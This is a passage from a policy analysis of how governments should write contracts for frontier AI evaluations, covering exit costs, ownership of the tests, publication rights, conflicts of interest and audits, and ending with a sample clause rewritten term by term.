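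DSIT's order with RAND Europe lets the department amend the contract on its own, with 30 working days' notice, to comply with guidance from the Information Commissioner or a relevant government body. The term is in an annex on personal data, so DSIT probably couldn't use it to change the research. But it is a useful precedent, because a supplier agreed to let the buyer rewrite part of the contract if official guidance changed.

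The contract can also include a disclaimer of any promise about future regulation, which has almost no drawback. In Britain the disclaimer mainly prevents misunderstandings, because courts wouldn't enforce a promise not to regulate. It is more valuable in the United States, where the government's liability to the thrifts depended on how judges read the agreements. No published evaluation contract seems to include one, although British councils often put a similar disclaimer in agreements with property developers. Governments need it most when they accept access or credits from a frontier AI developer, because the developer might expect lighter rules in return.

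### Keeping alternatives to one supplier

Without an exclusivity clause, the government can hire a second evaluator or set up an inspectorate while the contract is still running. California had promised exclusivity on State Route 91 and had to pay to end it. Refusing exclusivity also makes it easier to check the supplier's work, but the government may lose a volume discount. Vought accepts that trade-off and suggests that agencies favour bidders that don't impose minimum spending, exclusive discounts or fixed contract lengths that concentrate purchases with one company.

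Hiring several suppliers goes further, but each may charge more because it gets less work, and the government has to give all of them security clearances and secure systems. Dividing a purchase into lots doesn't necessarily help. The AI Office's tender has six lots, but if the consortium testing for biological and chemical risks fails, the company building software for AI agents can't take over. Protection requires two suppliers that can do the same job. The framework that DSIT considered for AISI could have provided this, and CAISI's agreements with five biology suppliers probably do.

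Owning the tests is the other main defence against dependence. Under the European clauses, the buyer owns any data set that the supplier creates for the contract, can demand it in a common file format, and can make the supplier destroy its copies. The supplier keeps its older data sets, which the buyer can use only as far as the contract requires. An optional clause lets the buyer or a third party use these older data sets to develop the system further.

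An evaluation contract needs a stronger version of that option. If a new test depends on a question bank that only the old supplier can use, owning the rest is of little use to the government. But a supplier will charge more to give up ownership of a valuable test, because it can't then sell the test to anyone else. A permanent government licence is cheaper and works almost as well, provided it also lets other contractors use the test. The supplier could then sell the test to allied governments, but the contract should bar sales to developers, who could train their models on the questions.

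Government staff need training to make use of the code and data. Without it, an AI ministry would lack the kind of public alternative that helped ministers leave the probation contracts. M-25-22 lists knowledge transfer among the protections agencies can require. Training occupies the supplier's best people for a while, and civil servants who learn to test frontier models may leave for better pay. A contract should therefore provide training every year, so that the knowledge doesn't depend on two or three employees.

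### Publishing results without spoiling the tests

A right to publish makes it harder for a supplier to hide an unfavorable result and gives legislators evidence. A right to share findings with regulators helps even when publication would be dangerous. The European clauses let a buyer publish the conclusions of its audit of a supplier. M-25-22 is much narrower, since it only rules out contract terms that prevent an agency from disclosing the vendor's tests and results internally. An agency whose contract grants no broader right might have to ask its supplier before sending the results to Congress.

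DSIT's order with RAND Europe sensibly lists the technical bid, the cost breakdown and contact details as commercially sensitive, but not the findings.

The government should usually publish a test's method, the overall results and a few harmless examples, and keep the remaining questions secret. If the questions appear online, they may end up in the training data of the next model, whose score will then be a poor measure of its real abilities. Questions from a biology test could also give useful hints to someone planning an attack. Secrecy prevents outsiders from fully checking the results, so a regulator or a second evaluator should see everything.

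In M-25-22, Vought says that agencies should test a product on data that its vendor can't see. When a government buys evaluations, the vendor is the evaluator and has to see the test questions, so the contract must keep those questions from the frontier developer instead.

A publication right in the evaluator's contract isn't enough, because the results may contain confidential details of an unreleased model, obtained under the government's access agreement with the developer. If that agreement forbids disclosure, the evaluator's consent won't help. The government should negotiate both agreements together, and it may have to accept a delay before publication to get access at all. A right to publish also doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so better terms with suppliers wouldn't have kept CAISI publishing after the White House told it to stop.

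### Independence and outside audit

A contract can partly address political closeness by requiring the evaluator to disclose any money, shares or recent jobs that connect it or its staff to frontier developers. A cooling-off period can then keep staff from working on a former employer's models for a fixed time. Neither the American memorandum nor the European clauses include such a term. The Procurement Act's rules mainly address whether a conflict of interest gave a bidder an unfair advantage, rather than whether the evaluator will be honest about a model.

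The Commission's rules for outside experts, which cover recent contracts with developers, are a better model. The field is too small for a blanket ban, so a ban limited to individual staff and particular developers would be more practical, with exceptions allowed if the government publishes its reasons. Disclosure won't be enough if the evaluator's main client is the developer it tests, given how strongly payment affected the auditors in Gujarat.

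Audits by the national audit office help with committed money and poor supervision. Auditors can find out whether the government paid for evaluations it never used, or whether officials renewed a contract without checking the work. They can also give legislators an estimate of exit costs that is independent of the department and its supplier. Britain's Model Services Contract has a schedule on financial reports and audit rights. The audit clause in the European model is mainly for the buyer. The buyer pays the supplier a reasonable fee for cooperating, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. An audit costs little compared with a large contract, but it could be a burden on a nonprofit with a £60,000 contract. Financial auditors would also need technical help to judge the tests.

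### A weak clause, rewritten

Suppose an invented department is about to sign a £2 million-a-year evaluation contract with this clause:

> The Department will buy all its frontier AI evaluations from the Supplier for five years and will pay at least 80% of the annual charge each year. If a change in law or policy reduces the Supplier's income, the Department will make good the loss. The tests and results belong to the Supplier, and the Department will not disclose them without the Supplier's consent.

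A better version would be longer:

> 1. This contract lasts two years, but ends after 12 months unless the Department confirms in writing that it wants to continue.
> 2. The Department may end the contract at any time on 60 days' notice. It will pay for completed work and up to £300,000 towards the unavoidable costs listed in Annex A. It will not pay for lost profit.
> 3. The Department may buy evaluations from others or carry them out itself. It promises no minimum amount of work.
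> 4. If a new law or official standard changes the evaluations the Department needs, the Department may change or add tests at the rates in Annex B. The Supplier bears its own costs of complying with laws that apply to evaluators generally.
> 5. Nothing in this contract promises that any law or policy will stay the same, or limits the powers of Parliament, ministers or regulators.
> 6. The Department owns the tests, code and results that the Supplier produces under this contract. It may use any older material needed to run them, and may let other contractors do so on its behalf.
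> 7. The Department may publish its findings and may share all results with regulators and the National Audit Office, which may inspect the Supplier's records of this contract. Before publication, the Supplier has 10 working days to point out errors, or details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. The Department makes the final decision.
> 8. The Supplier will disclose its own and its staff's financial ties to frontier developers. Nobody who worked for a developer in the past 12 months may test its models, unless the Department publishes its reasons for an exception.
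> 9. Each year the Supplier will train at least three of the Department's staff, who will then rerun one evaluation without its help.

The first two terms reduce the cost of leaving. Under the original clause, a department that left after one year would owe 80% of £2 million for each of the four remaining years, a total of £6.4 million. Under the new version, it would owe at most £300,000 beyond payment for work already done. If officials put the chance of leaving after a year at 25%, the original clause adds about £1.5 million in expected cost (25% of the £6.1 million difference), unless the supplier would accept a smaller payment. The department could ask bidders to price both versions and compare the discount for the guarantee with that figure. Term 1 also requires someone to decide to continue the contract, so it can't carry on just because nobody reviewed it.

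Term 3 removes the promise that would have prevented the department from hiring a second evaluator or opening an inspectorate. It also removes the supplier's guaranteed income, so Annex A has to cover any equipment the supplier buys only for this contract, or a small organisation might not bid.

Term 4 replaces an open-ended promise to protect the supplier's income. Under it, the department pays for the tests it orders but not for business the supplier loses. In Britain, the tender notice should also describe the option to add tests, and Annex B should list the kinds of tests the department might add. Otherwise, a competitor could argue that the addition needed a new tender. Term 5 prevents the supplier from later claiming that the department had implicitly promised stable rules.

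Terms 6 and 7 stop the supplier from taking the tests away or vetoing publication. It can still review a draft to correct mistakes and protect the questions, which are the two good reasons for showing it one. The department could rely on term 7 for unreleased models only if its access agreements had matching terms. Term 8 allows an exception for cases where the only qualified tester has recently left the developer.

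The last term tests whether the department depends on the supplier. If the three officials can't rerun an evaluation without help, the department finds out while the supplier is still under contract to teach them.
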